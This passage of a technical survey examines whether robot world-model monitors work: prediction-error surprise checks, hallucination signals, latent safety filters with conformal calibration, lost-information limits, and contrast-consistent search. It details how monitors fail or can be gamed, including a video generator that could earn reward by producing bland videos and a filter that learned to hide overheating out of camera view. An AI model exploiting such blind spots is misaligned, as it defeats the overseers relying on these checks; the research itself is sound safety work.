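In 19 of the 66 pairs that the standard test counts as successes, the error at the site of the violation was no higher for the impossible video, so the extra error came from elsewhere in the scene. In another 24 pairs, averaging hid a correct local signal.

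By the end of training, the measures agreed on about 89 percent of pairs, but accuracy was still near chance. Local scoring didn't consistently raise accuracy in other models either. Accuracy on continuous motion fell from about 80 to 54 percent for a model trained on similar child's-eye footage, but rose from about 68 to 73 percent for a much larger V-JEPA.

Overseers could use the same method on a robot by recording the error for the patches around the cup as well as the total error. They would need to know in advance which patches to check, and an unexpected hazard may be in other patches.

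### Six checks on prediction error

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested directly whether the error measures what monitors would use it for. They propose six checks:

| Check | Test |
|---|---|
| Readout | See whether a linear probe on frozen latent states can separate possible from impossible events in new scenes |
| Geometry | Measure how far, and in what direction, latent states move when only the appearance or only the physics changes |
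| Action | Keep the observed outcome fixed and see whether supplying the wrong action raises the error |
| Appearance and static content | Recolor a clip or repeat a single frame, and compare the error with the original's |
| Physical validity | See whether impossible events have higher error under each kind of motion and appearance |
| Calibration | Fix an error threshold on some scenes, then count false alarms and misses on others |

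A model can pass the readout and geometry checks and still have uninformative prediction errors, because those checks test only its latent states. The checks for physical validity and calibration come closest to what a monitor has to do.

### The falling sphere

For those two checks, Hristov and colleagues simulated a sphere falling toward a small platform that was either solid or split by a gap. The sphere then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping over the gap and falling through the solid platform are physically impossible, while the other two combinations are possible.

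They rendered these four cases in 256 configurations, varying the sphere's size and starting position, the colors and the camera. Each case came in three versions: with the original colors, with the hue shifted throughout, and with the hue shifted partway through. That makes 256 × 4 × 3 = 3,072 clips. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each four-second clip and forecast the remaining three.

The stopping and falling versions of a scene share their first second, so the model makes the same forecast for both, and any difference in error depends only on which outcome is closer to that forecast. The clips with a sudden hue shift also keep the two versions matched.

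Stopping had the higher average error on both surfaces, though it was impossible over the gap and lawful on the solid platform. With the original colors, the impossible outcome's error was 0.0069 higher than the lawful one's over the gap, but 0.0067 lower on the platform. The error tracked the sphere's motion regardless of whether it was lawful. Shifting the hue throughout the clip gave the same reversal. If Hristov and colleagues had averaged over the two surfaces, the differences would have nearly canceled out, and they would have missed both effects.

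They then set one threshold on 24 separate configurations, choosing the value that best separated lawful from impossible clips, and applied it to the 256 new ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the lawful clips that pass and the impossible clips that trigger an alarm. These are the results with the original colors:

| Surface | Lawful clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy |
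|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
| Both | 68.9% | 23.2% | 53.9% |

On solid platforms, this monitor raised an alarm every time the sphere came to rest normally, as a cup does when an arm sets it down. Tests only over gaps would not have shown this, and the monitor would have seemed to work fairly well.

Reversing the rule on solid platforms, so that low error triggers the alarm, would rank about 92 percent of lawful and impossible clips in the right order. But an overseer couldn't choose the right rule without knowing whether the platform was solid, and someone who knows that can already tell from the sphere's motion whether the outcome was lawful.

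The experiment shows that success on one set of impossible events can reverse when the surroundings change, but it doesn't explain why stopping had the higher error. The model may extend the fall whatever lies below. The solid and split platforms also differ in their shadows and in what they hide from the camera, although these differences can't affect the comparison of two outcomes on one surface until the sphere is close to the platform. All the clips come from one family of simulated scenes, and the predictor was the original V-JEPA 2, which receives no actions, so the result doesn't establish that V-JEPA 2-AC would fail in the same way on a real table.

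### Still frames and recolored clips

If prediction error measured physical surprise, it should be very low for a clip in which nothing happens. Hristov and colleagues took 192 simulated videos of colliding, toppling and floating objects from the Physion++ benchmark, cut them into 16-frame windows, and made still versions by repeating a window's first, middle or last frame.

The still versions had higher error on average than the original windows. In a typical video, about 84 percent of the original windows had error no higher than the average of their still versions. Unexpectedly, shifting the hue or darkening the picture throughout a clip lowered the error slightly, although the physics was the same.

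These results warrant some caution because 16 identical frames are an unusual input for a model trained on natural video. The scoring software also encoded all 16 frames together before selecting the past ones, so information about the future could have affected the forecast. The sphere experiment didn't have this problem.

These shortcuts matter more once another system is trained to produce low error. *PhysForce* (2026) trains a video generator by rewarding it for low V-JEPA error. It counts the error only in regions where something relevant is changing, and it filters out videos that are static, too busy or visually degraded. Without these steps, the generator could earn reward by making bland or damaged videos instead of improving their physics.

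### What the latent states contain

V-JEPA 2 seems to encode some physical information, despite the weak results for prediction error. On IntPhys 2, with recolored and darkened clips included, a linear probe on V-JEPA 2 correctly classified events as possible or impossible 58 percent of the time, a modest but real advantage over VideoMAE2 at 49 percent and simple color and motion statistics at 50 percent. With only the original colors, V-JEPA 2 scored 55 percent, and its lead over the simple statistics was uncertain. Another probe was 98 percent accurate at identifying which of four color treatments a clip had received.

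The encoder looked better in the geometry check. A large hue shift moved a latent state 57 percent of the typical distance between unrelated videos in the first layer that Hristov and colleagues measured, but only 8 percent in the final layer. Yet distances between latent states barely helped to predict differences in error in the sphere experiment. Adding them to a model that used only the scene conditions and simple visual statistics raised R² from 0.771 to 0.774. Making appearance less prominent in the latent space evidently doesn't ensure that the error will follow the physics.

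### Correct, zero and reversed actions

World models for robots also receive actions, which makes a useful control possible. Hristov and colleagues simulated the outcome of a known action, then had each model forecast that outcome from the correct action, from no movement at all, and from the reverse action. The observed frames stayed the same, so only the forecast could change. They used LeWorldModel and two other models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which share a frozen image encoder. The table gives the average rise in error over 256 episodes at full action strength:

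| Model and task | Zero instead of correct action | Reversed instead of correct action |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, TwoRooms | 1.463 | 1.884 |
| LeWorldModel, PushT | 0.167 | 0.383 |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 0.0018 | 0.0036 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | 0.0018 | 0.0035 |

All the models passed. Overseers can easily repeat the test on a robot's existing recordings, without moving the arm. In the table, reversing the action raised LeWorldModel's error about a hundred times as much as DINO-WM's on the same PushT outcomes, but the two models' errors are on different scales, so this doesn't show which model is better.

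Color changes also raised the error, often by more than changes in action did. Hristov and colleagues compared a hue change with a reversed action, matched by how much each altered the picture. The hue change raised DINO-WM's error by 0.050, and the reversed action raised it by 0.003. For JEPA-WM, the increases were 0.017 and 0.003. The hue change also had the larger effect on LeWorldModel. A monitor on a real robot might therefore react more strongly to a change in lighting than to an arm that moved the wrong way.

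The choice of color also affected the error. In PushT, the agent that pushes the block is blue and the block is gray. Painting the block blue gave LeWorldModel a higher error than painting it orange in 233 of 256 episodes, although both changes altered the pixels by almost the same amount.

Maes and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion about LeWorldModel. In three simulated environments, its prediction error rose significantly when objects teleported, but the rise after a sudden color change was smaller and not significant. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) found larger effects in similar models, where giving the model an action from another clip, or comparing its forecast with another clip's outcome, raised the error by a factor of ten to a thousand.

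These results are compatible with the later ones, because prediction error can rise sharply after a blatant violation and also rise for harmless reasons. Teleporting objects and swapped clips are blatant violations, and a monitor would probably detect their real equivalents, such as someone taking the cup away. But these results are weak evidence that it would detect a cup two centimeters too close to the edge.

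### Predicting bad forecasts before the outcome

Since the error comes too late, it would help to estimate it in advance. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for warning signs in a 350-million-parameter model that closely follows Dreamer 4, a recent member of the Dreamer series. They call a rollout a hallucination when it looks convincing but differs from what would really happen. In one example, the ball in Pong teleports back into play after a point. In others, the model redraws an unfamiliar maze with walls from a maze in its training data, or produces nearly the same future whatever action it receives.

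They propose three signals, all of which the software can compute before the agent acts:

- The round-trip residual, ‖ẑ − E(D(ẑ))‖. This is the gap between a forecast and the encoding of its decoded image, the same re-encoding test that can check a decoder's pictures.
- Flow instability. The model starts from random noise and turns it into a forecast in several steps, estimating the final result at each one. The signal measures how much this estimate keeps changing in the second half of the process.
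- Variance between seeds. The software repeats the forecast from different random noise, with the same past and the same action, and measures how much the results differ.

All three signals also rise when a scene contains a lot of motion, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical change in the latent state from one step to the next. Without this correction, the signals would partly measure motion, and prediction error has the same kind of problem.

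On 9,000 held-out sequences, each corrected signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with the quality of the rollout. Quality was measured by comparing the decoded rollout with the real video, with credit only for doing better than a repeat of the last frame. The correlation is strong for signals that require no labels or extra training. But the sequences came from 200 tasks, so some of it may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks, whereas a monitor on one robot has to pick out the bad forecasts within a task. The quality measure also depends on pixels, so a small object in the wrong place may hardly affect it.

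Only part of the method applies to V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel. They produce a single forecast with no random noise, so flow instability and variance between seeds aren't available as signals. The round-trip residual would need a decoder fitted afterward. Robot monitors often compare several separately trained predictors instead, and set their alarm thresholds statistically.

### The data these signals need

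Showing that the signals work takes much more data than computing them, because it requires comparing them with real outcomes. Computing them takes little data beyond an estimate of typical motion for each task. Hansen and Wang built a dataset of 427 hours of simulated video covering 210 tasks, with the action and reward recorded at every step and a live simulator for each task. They trained on 200 tasks and kept the other ten out of training to test on unfamiliar tasks.

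The signals were highest in situations that the training data rarely covered, and Hansen and Wang argue that poor coverage is the main cause of hallucination. A partial remedy is to sample the existing recordings evenly by task instead of by frame, which improved the rollouts and lowered all three signals.

For the ten unfamiliar tasks, they collected 50 new trajectories per task and continued training. In one version, the agent used the round-trip residual to choose actions whose forecasts looked least reliable, and so gathered data where the model was weakest. The table gives planning performance on a scale from 0 to 1:

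| Extra data for each new task | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| 50 trajectories with no movement | 0.163 |
| 50 trajectories of random actions | 0.228 |
| 50 trajectories chosen by the residual | 0.325 |
| 50 trajectories from experts | 0.362 |
| 50 trajectories from people playing | 0.362 |

Random data made planning worse even though it greatly improved the pictures, so the choice of data matters as much as the amount. Each task was scored on only three episodes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Seeking out unreliable forecasts is also much safer in a simulator than on a real table, where it could mean trying the actions most likely to break a cup.

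Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots with noisy sensors and partly hidden scenes. Hidden facts are a particular problem for signals based on coverage. The table with the unlatched folding leaf, for example, would look familiar on camera, so forecasts from different seeds could agree that the cup will stay where the arm puts it. Fifty more recordings from the same camera wouldn't reveal the danger unless the leaf gave way in one of them.

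## Can a safety monitor act on the latent forecast directly?

A robot that chooses several actions a second can't wait for a person to inspect a picture or a probe reading. A safety filter is software that checks each action a planner or human operator proposes, and either lets it through or replaces it with a backup action, such as braking. A latent safety filter uses the latent forecast directly to make this decision, so nobody has to decode anything while the robot is running. People contribute beforehand by labeling recordings of failures.

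Much of the later work builds on a design by Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. It has four steps:

1. People mark the recorded camera frames that show a failure, such as candy spilled on the table.
2. The encoder turns the frames into latent states. A small network, the failure classifier, learns to give safe states a positive score ℓ(z) and failures a negative one.
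3. A reachability analysis computes from which latent states the robot can still avoid failure.
4. The filter overrides any proposed action that would leave this set.

The third step is necessary because the classifier alone would react too late. A cup that has begun to slide off the table hasn't fallen yet, so the classifier may still call it safe. The analysis therefore gives each latent state a second score, V(z), which is the lowest classifier score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

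V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ V(ẑₐ) }

Here ẑₐ is the latent forecast for action a. Suppose the classifier scores the sliding cup at 0.6, and the robot has three possible actions, whose forecasts have V scores of −0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. The best of these is −0.3, so V(z) is also −0.3. The negative score means the cup will fall whatever the robot does.

When a state consists of only a few numbers, engineers can solve this equation on a grid. Latent states are far too large for that, so Nakamura and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one network that estimates V and another that picks the safest action. They trained both on rollouts from the world model, so training required no more real spills. In operation, the filter computes the forecast for the proposed action and allows the action only if the forecast's V is above a small positive threshold.

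### Tests with blocks and a bag of candy

In the first test, which was simple enough to have a known answer, a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle. The filter received only a camera image and the car's heading. Of 250 starting points from which the car could stay safe, the filter kept it safe in 240, and a filter with access to the car's true position did so in 246.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced the share with a toppled block from 36 to 20 percent and raised the share of safe lifts from 64 to 80 percent. An alternative filter, which estimated the probability of failure, reduced toppling to 22 percent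 of attempts only at a setting where the arm left 70 percent of its attempts unfinished.

The third test used a real Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model was a version of DINO-WM trained on 1,300 recordings, including 150 with spills. Nakamura and colleagues first paired the filter with a deliberately bad policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and 3 of those 4 spills were a single Skittle. A good policy spilled one Skittle in 15 attempts both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with safe behavior.

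### Mistakes the filter inherits

V is computed from forecasts, so the predictor's errors carry over to the filter. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model on recordings with no right turns, the filter was too cautious and classified a state as unsafe whenever the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

Bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and more papery than the Skittles bags in the training data, caused the opposite mistake. The filter still worked for Skittles bags in new colors but failed to prevent spills from classic and peanut M&M's bags. With the classic bags, it began to override the lift before any candy fell, but too late. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognized the new bags as similar to the old ones, while the predictor had never learned how they move.

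### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

A filter's threshold determines how many unsafe actions it lets through and how many safe ones it blocks. Conformal calibration is a statistical method for choosing the threshold from known failures without assuming that the model is accurate.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies it to a robot that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. The filter is simpler than the one above. It computes a rollout for the next few actions, takes the highest predicted probability of a spill, and accepts the actions if this is below a threshold ε. The paper compares a world model that received only camera images with one that also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper.

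To calibrate each filter, they recorded 50 spills and noted the spill probability that the model had predicted for each one. They wanted the filter to accept at most 12 percent of actions that cause a spill. The rule for n recorded failures and a permitted miss rate δ is to set ε to the k-th lowest of the recorded probabilities, where

k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋ = ⌊0.12 × 51⌋ = 6

The rule assumes that the next spill comes from the same source as the 50 recorded ones, so that all orderings of the 51 predicted probabilities are equally likely. This assumption is called exchangeability. The filter wrongly accepts the new spill only if its predicted probability is below the sixth-lowest recorded one, which puts it among the six lowest of the 51. The chance of this is at most 6/51, or 11.8 percent. The bound holds even for a bad model, but a bad model makes the filter refuse more safe actions.

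For the camera-only model, the threshold came out at 0.02, because the model had assigned low probabilities to many real spills. With touch it was 0.24. Kim and colleagues then ran 50 trials with full bottles and 50 with empty ones for each model:

| Trials in which the filter let the robot pour | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle (a spill) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle (harmless) | 18% | 60% |

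Both filters came close to the 12 percent target. But the camera-only filter allowed pouring at almost the same rate whether the bottle was full or empty, so it achieved its low miss rate by refusing nearly everything.

The guarantee limits the share of dangerous actions that the filter accepts, averaged over all kinds of danger and over possible calibration sets. The filter can still miss one particular kind of danger more often than that limit.

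Exchangeability also breaks easily. It was plausible in the rice test because the same policy tilted the same kind of bottle during calibration and testing. A planner that searches for attractive actions produces a different mix of dangers than the recordings contain. It also gives the filter many chances to fail. If the filter had an independent 2 percent chance of missing each dangerous action, at least one of the 40 dangerous candidates in the earlier cup example would get past it 55 percent of the time.

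### Forecasts that jump from failure to safety

A filter may also have to deal with a danger missing from the recordings. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car and two forbidden zones. In the training data, the car never enters one of the zones. In a rollout into that zone, the forecast car jumped out to a safe place. A filter that relies on this rollout will classify the zone as harmless, since every path into it appears to end safely.

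Looking for strange forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because the state after the jump looks perfectly ordinary. Seo and colleagues therefore check the whole step from one latent state to the next. Their method, UNISafe, trains several extra predictors on the same data from different random starting weights. The predictors tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to disagree where they had little. Each one outputs a probability distribution pₖ over the next latent state, and their disagreement is

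u = H( (1/K) Σ pₖ ) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

where K is the number of predictors and H measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the predictors give the same broad distribution, u is zero, so ordinary randomness doesn't trigger an alarm. If each one is confident about a different outcome, u is large. UNISafe treats any step with u above a threshold as a failure in its own right, and then repeats the reachability analysis. The resulting filter steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

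In a version of the car test where the recordings contained no failures, this filter recognized 95 percent of unsafe states, compared with 56 percent for a variant that judged only how unusual the predicted state was.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Here are some of the results from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
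|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the older filter, but it overrode about five times as many actions. The last version had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, mainly because the robot often didn't finish. UNISafe also prevented more collapses than the older filter when both were tested on a real Jenga tower, using replays of 50 action sequences that had previously knocked it down.

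Seo and colleagues also used conformal calibration to set the threshold for u, but they had no examples of unfamiliar failures, so they calibrated on ordinary recordings. Unlike the guarantee for rice, theirs therefore limits false alarms in familiar situations and gives no minimum rate for detecting unfamiliar ones.

Predictors can also agree on a wrong answer. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer on four simulated control tasks. Rollouts that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift toward familiar parts of the latent space. The predictors' disagreement then fell, while the forecasts remained far from what happened. A long rollout can therefore look more trustworthy toward the end, even though it has already gone wrong.

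### Widening the margin after observed errors

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a car that enters a slippery area and moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's predictors continued to agree, and the car crashed, but prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the area.

Their filter uses this error to decide how cautious to be. From recent errors it computes a radius q, and it then considers every latent state within that radius of the next forecast:

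V̄(ẑ) = min { V(z) : ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q }

The filter acts on this worst nearby score instead of the forecast's own score. The two scores are nearly the same when the forecasts have been accurate, because q is then small. Forecast errors increase q, which makes the filter intervene earlier.

In the experiments, the filter initially set the radius q to cover about 80 percent of recent errors. This target percentage rose by 4 points whenever an error exceeded q and fell by 1 point after each step when none did. The method also uses errors from a set of calibration recordings to cap q, because a very large radius would include latent states that correspond to no real scene.

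Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm tossing a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. They replayed successful and failed throws under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. When the world model received camera frames that were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best of the others. In simulation with similar disturbances, UNISafe had fewer failures, but it often stopped the arm from finishing the task.

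Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often errors exceed the radius. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps where this happens is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

where T is the number of steps, α is the target share, λ sets how fast the target adapts, and α_cal and α_traj are tolerances used in setting the cap. With the values from the tomato test (α = 0.2, λ = 0.05, and 0.25 for both tolerances), a ten-second run of 150 steps gives a bound of 56 percent, with 75 percent confidence. That is a weak promise, and it concerns errors in the latent space, not dropped tomatoes. It also assumes exchangeability, which the filter itself can break by making the robot do things absent from the calibration recordings.

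Like any monitor based on prediction error, the filter reacts only after a forecast has gone wrong, and a harmless change in lighting can make it too cautious.

### States that share a latent state

All of these filters read the latent state, so none of them can use a fact that the encoder has dropped. The set of real states that an encoder maps to the same latent state is called a fiber. Write x for the real state, g(x) for what the sensors record, and Φ(x) = E(g(x)) for the resulting latent state. A filter r receives the latent state and a proposed action u. If two real states x and x′ are on the same fiber, then Φ(x) = Φ(x′), and therefore

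r(Φ(x), u) = r(Φ(x′), u)

Suppose an encoder discards information about how much liquid is in a cup, so a half-full cup and one full to the brim have the same latent state. Tilting the cup slightly is safe in the first case and causes a spill in the second, but the filter must classify both tilts the same way. More training data or a larger filter can't change this. The same limit applies to a decoder and to a reporter, which is a model trained to answer questions from another model's latent states. If either uses random noise, its individual outputs may differ, but each possible output will have the same probability for both cups.

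Remembering earlier latent states helps only if the two latent histories differed at some point. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an example in which they never differ. A cart on a track balances a pole, and the encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so the latent forecasts can be perfectly accurate. In two simulated runs, the pole moved identically but the cart did not. One cart ran off the track after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0. Between those times, one cart was off the track and the other was still on it, but the latent states, actions and prediction errors were the same in both runs.

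Ordinary JEPA training permits encoders like this. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove it for some linear systems. The encoder in their proof keeps only the parts of the state that settle on their own and rescales them to form a Gaussian cloud. Its forecasts are exact and it satisfies SIGReg, but its latent state contains nothing about the unstable parts. To fix this, they train another network to infer the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence. If the network can do so exactly in a linear system, the encoder has kept every direction in which those actions can move the state. The guarantee doesn't cover things the robot's actions don't affect, such as the position of a person's hand.

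Engineers can allow for lost information by adding a safety margin. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out conditions under which a safety proof in the latent space carries over to the real system, with a margin for errors in the latent forecasts. Mootz and colleagues add a second margin for the fiber, which they call the fiber defect, D(z). They choose one reference state on each fiber and measure how far the true safety h can fall below its value there. If the latent score φ(z) never exceeds the reference state's true safety, then every reachable state x on the fiber satisfies

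h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

For the cup, h might be the distance from the liquid to the rim. If that distance is 3 centimeters in the reference cup and 0.5 centimeters in the fullest cup on the fiber, D is 2.5, so a latent score of 3 guarantees a distance of only 0.5 centimeters.

To see whether training can reduce this margin, the researchers trained 30 pairs of small encoders for the cart and pole, adding to one encoder in each pair a loss that required the cart's position to be readable from the latent state. On a safety scale from 1 at the center of the track to 0 at its ends, the typical estimated defect was 0.80 without the extra loss and 0.03 with it. After subtracting both margins, 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss still had a region that the filter could treat as safe, while none of the 29 usable ordinary encoders did. Prediction error was slightly higher on average with the extra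 loss, so it didn't reveal this advantage. All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track in testing, so the extra loss mainly improved what engineers could hope to prove about the encoders.

### How many safe actions must a filter refuse?

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state, which engineers rarely have outside a simulator. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose a measure, the overlap, that needs only recorded actions labeled as safe or hazardous. Two recordings almost never have the same latent state, so the method groups similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

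They prove that if a filter gives one verdict per cell and accepts no recorded hazard, the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards. To accept no hazard, the filter must refuse every cell where bⱼ is above zero, along with all the safe actions in it. The share of safe actions it refuses is therefore at least

overlap = Σ(aⱼ over cells with bⱼ > 0) / Σ(aⱼ over all cells)

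A filter that refuses exactly these cells and no others reaches this minimum, which completes the proof.

Take 100 safe actions and 10 hazards, divided into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | Accept |
| B | 30 | 2 | Refuse |
| C | 10 | 8 | Refuse |

The filter has to refuse cells B and C, which contain 40 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 40 percent. If the overseers let the filter accept cell B, it refuses only 10 percent of safe actions but misses 2 of the 10 hazards. A different encoder might separate the two hazards in cell B from the 30 safe actions and avoid this trade-off.

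The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If every recording had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so comparing encoders makes sense only with the same number of cells. A trained classifier can distinguish actions within a cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests, but it still can't distinguish two real states on the same fiber.

### Three places to use the safety labels

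The November study used this measure to compare three designs for a filter. In a simulated maze, a planner pushes a ball toward a goal. The camera can see a block, which is in a different place in each episode. An action is labeled hazardous if the ball hits a wall or the block, either during the push or while braking afterward. In the first design, a classifier reads the planner's latent state, which was learned without safety labels. In the second, the labels also help train the world model. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels, so the filter has its own latent state.

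Mootz and colleagues calibrated all three filters to miss 2 percent of hazards. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

| Measure | Planner's latent state | Labels added to world model | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
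| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner's encoder had discarded almost all information about the block. Moving the block changed the latent state by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between scenes. The encoder's training included the remedy proposed by Toso and colleagues, but this didn't train it to retain information about the block because the ball's actions don't move the block.

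The first filter still met its conformal target, accepting 1.8 percent of hazards overall. But it accepted 15 percent of the hazards caused by the block, which didn't show in the overall rate because wall hazards were much more common. That rate would be badly misleading if the block were a person, so overseers should calibrate, or at least test, a filter separately for each kind of danger they care about.

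With the separate-encoder filter, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter. Episodes ending in contact with a wall fell from 37 to 6 percent, and those ending in contact with the block fell from 11 to 1 percent. The other two filters had slightly fewer wall contacts, largely because they stopped the ball in more than 60 percent of episodes. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the filters were calibrated on random actions, not on the planner's choices.

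Because the filter uses a separate encoder, it evaluates the current observation and the proposed action without using the planner's forecast. It can therefore detect a danger that the forecast omits, but its approval of an action doesn't show that the forecast is correct.

### When the robot needs another sensor

A separate encoder can recover the block because the camera recorded it. If two real states x and x′ produce the same sensor readings, then g(x) = g(x′), and every encoder that uses those readings maps both states to the same latent state.

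Kim and colleagues tested a similar case on a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72 degrees Celsius. With both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, it did so in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials.

They also measured how much the encoded images reduced uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot. The ordinary images removed at least 22 percent of the uncertainty and the infrared ones at least 80 percent. Much of this gap would not show up in plain accuracy. A probe on the ordinary images was right 87 percent of the time, mainly because most frames were safe, but its accuracy was 63 percent when safe and unsafe frames counted equally.

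A more troubling failure occurred in a related simulation, where a vehicle heated up inside a hot zone but the ordinary camera showed the damage only after the vehicle left. The filter trained on those images learned to keep the vehicle in the zone, where it overheated out of sight. The training labels were correct, but the world model could detect the failure only once it became visible, so staying in the zone got a good safety score.

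The extra sensor may be needed only during training. Kim and colleagues trained another wax model that received ordinary images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model had learned that lifting the pan lowers the risk, but it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was, so its filter intervened earlier and at much more variable temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera.

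Before buying a sensor, engineers can train a new network to predict the safety labels from the raw recordings. If it succeeds, the information is there and the world model's encoder has lost it. If it fails, the information may be missing, or the network may be too weak to find it. Here is how this applies to the examples so far:

| Hidden fact | Where the information was lost | What could recover it |
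|---|---|---|
| Block in the maze | Encoder | A separate encoder using the same images |
| Rice in an opaque bottle | Recent images | A touch sensor, or a memory of someone filling the bottle |
| Temperature of the wax | Mostly the camera | An infrared camera |
| Unlatched table leaf | Camera | A sensor on the latch, or a person checking it |

A new sensor helps only if its readings reach the filter. Training can discard them, as Tan and colleagues found with touch readings that their model didn't have to predict. Kim and colleagues avoided this in their wax test by training the model to reconstruct the infrared images, which encouraged it to keep the temperature information. In the rice test, they also passed the encoded touch reading directly to the failure classifier, so the classifier didn't depend on the predictor to preserve it.

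## Can consistency tests catch false forecasts without labels?

Safety filters are trained on failures that people have labeled, and probes are trained on facts that people have measured. Neither kind of label exists for a fact that nobody can check. A consistency test compares outputs that must be consistent with each other if they are all true. A mismatch proves that at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer.

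The best-known version, contrast-consistent search (CCS), comes from research on language models. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to look for signs of truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Activations are the language model's counterpart of a latent state, and its text may not reflect everything in them. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

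### Contrast-consistent search

CCS has four steps:

1. Answer a yes-or-no question both ways. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair.
2. Run the language model on both texts and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text, and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. Without this normalization, the easiest difference to find would be the final word.
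4. Train a linear probe that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true.

The training uses no right answers. It minimizes this quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalizes a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to one. The probe could avoid that penalty by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes a lack of confidence.

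| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

For the question about cats, the first row is right and the second is exactly wrong, but they have the same loss. So at best, CCS sorts the answers into two groups without determining which is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the higher accuracy.

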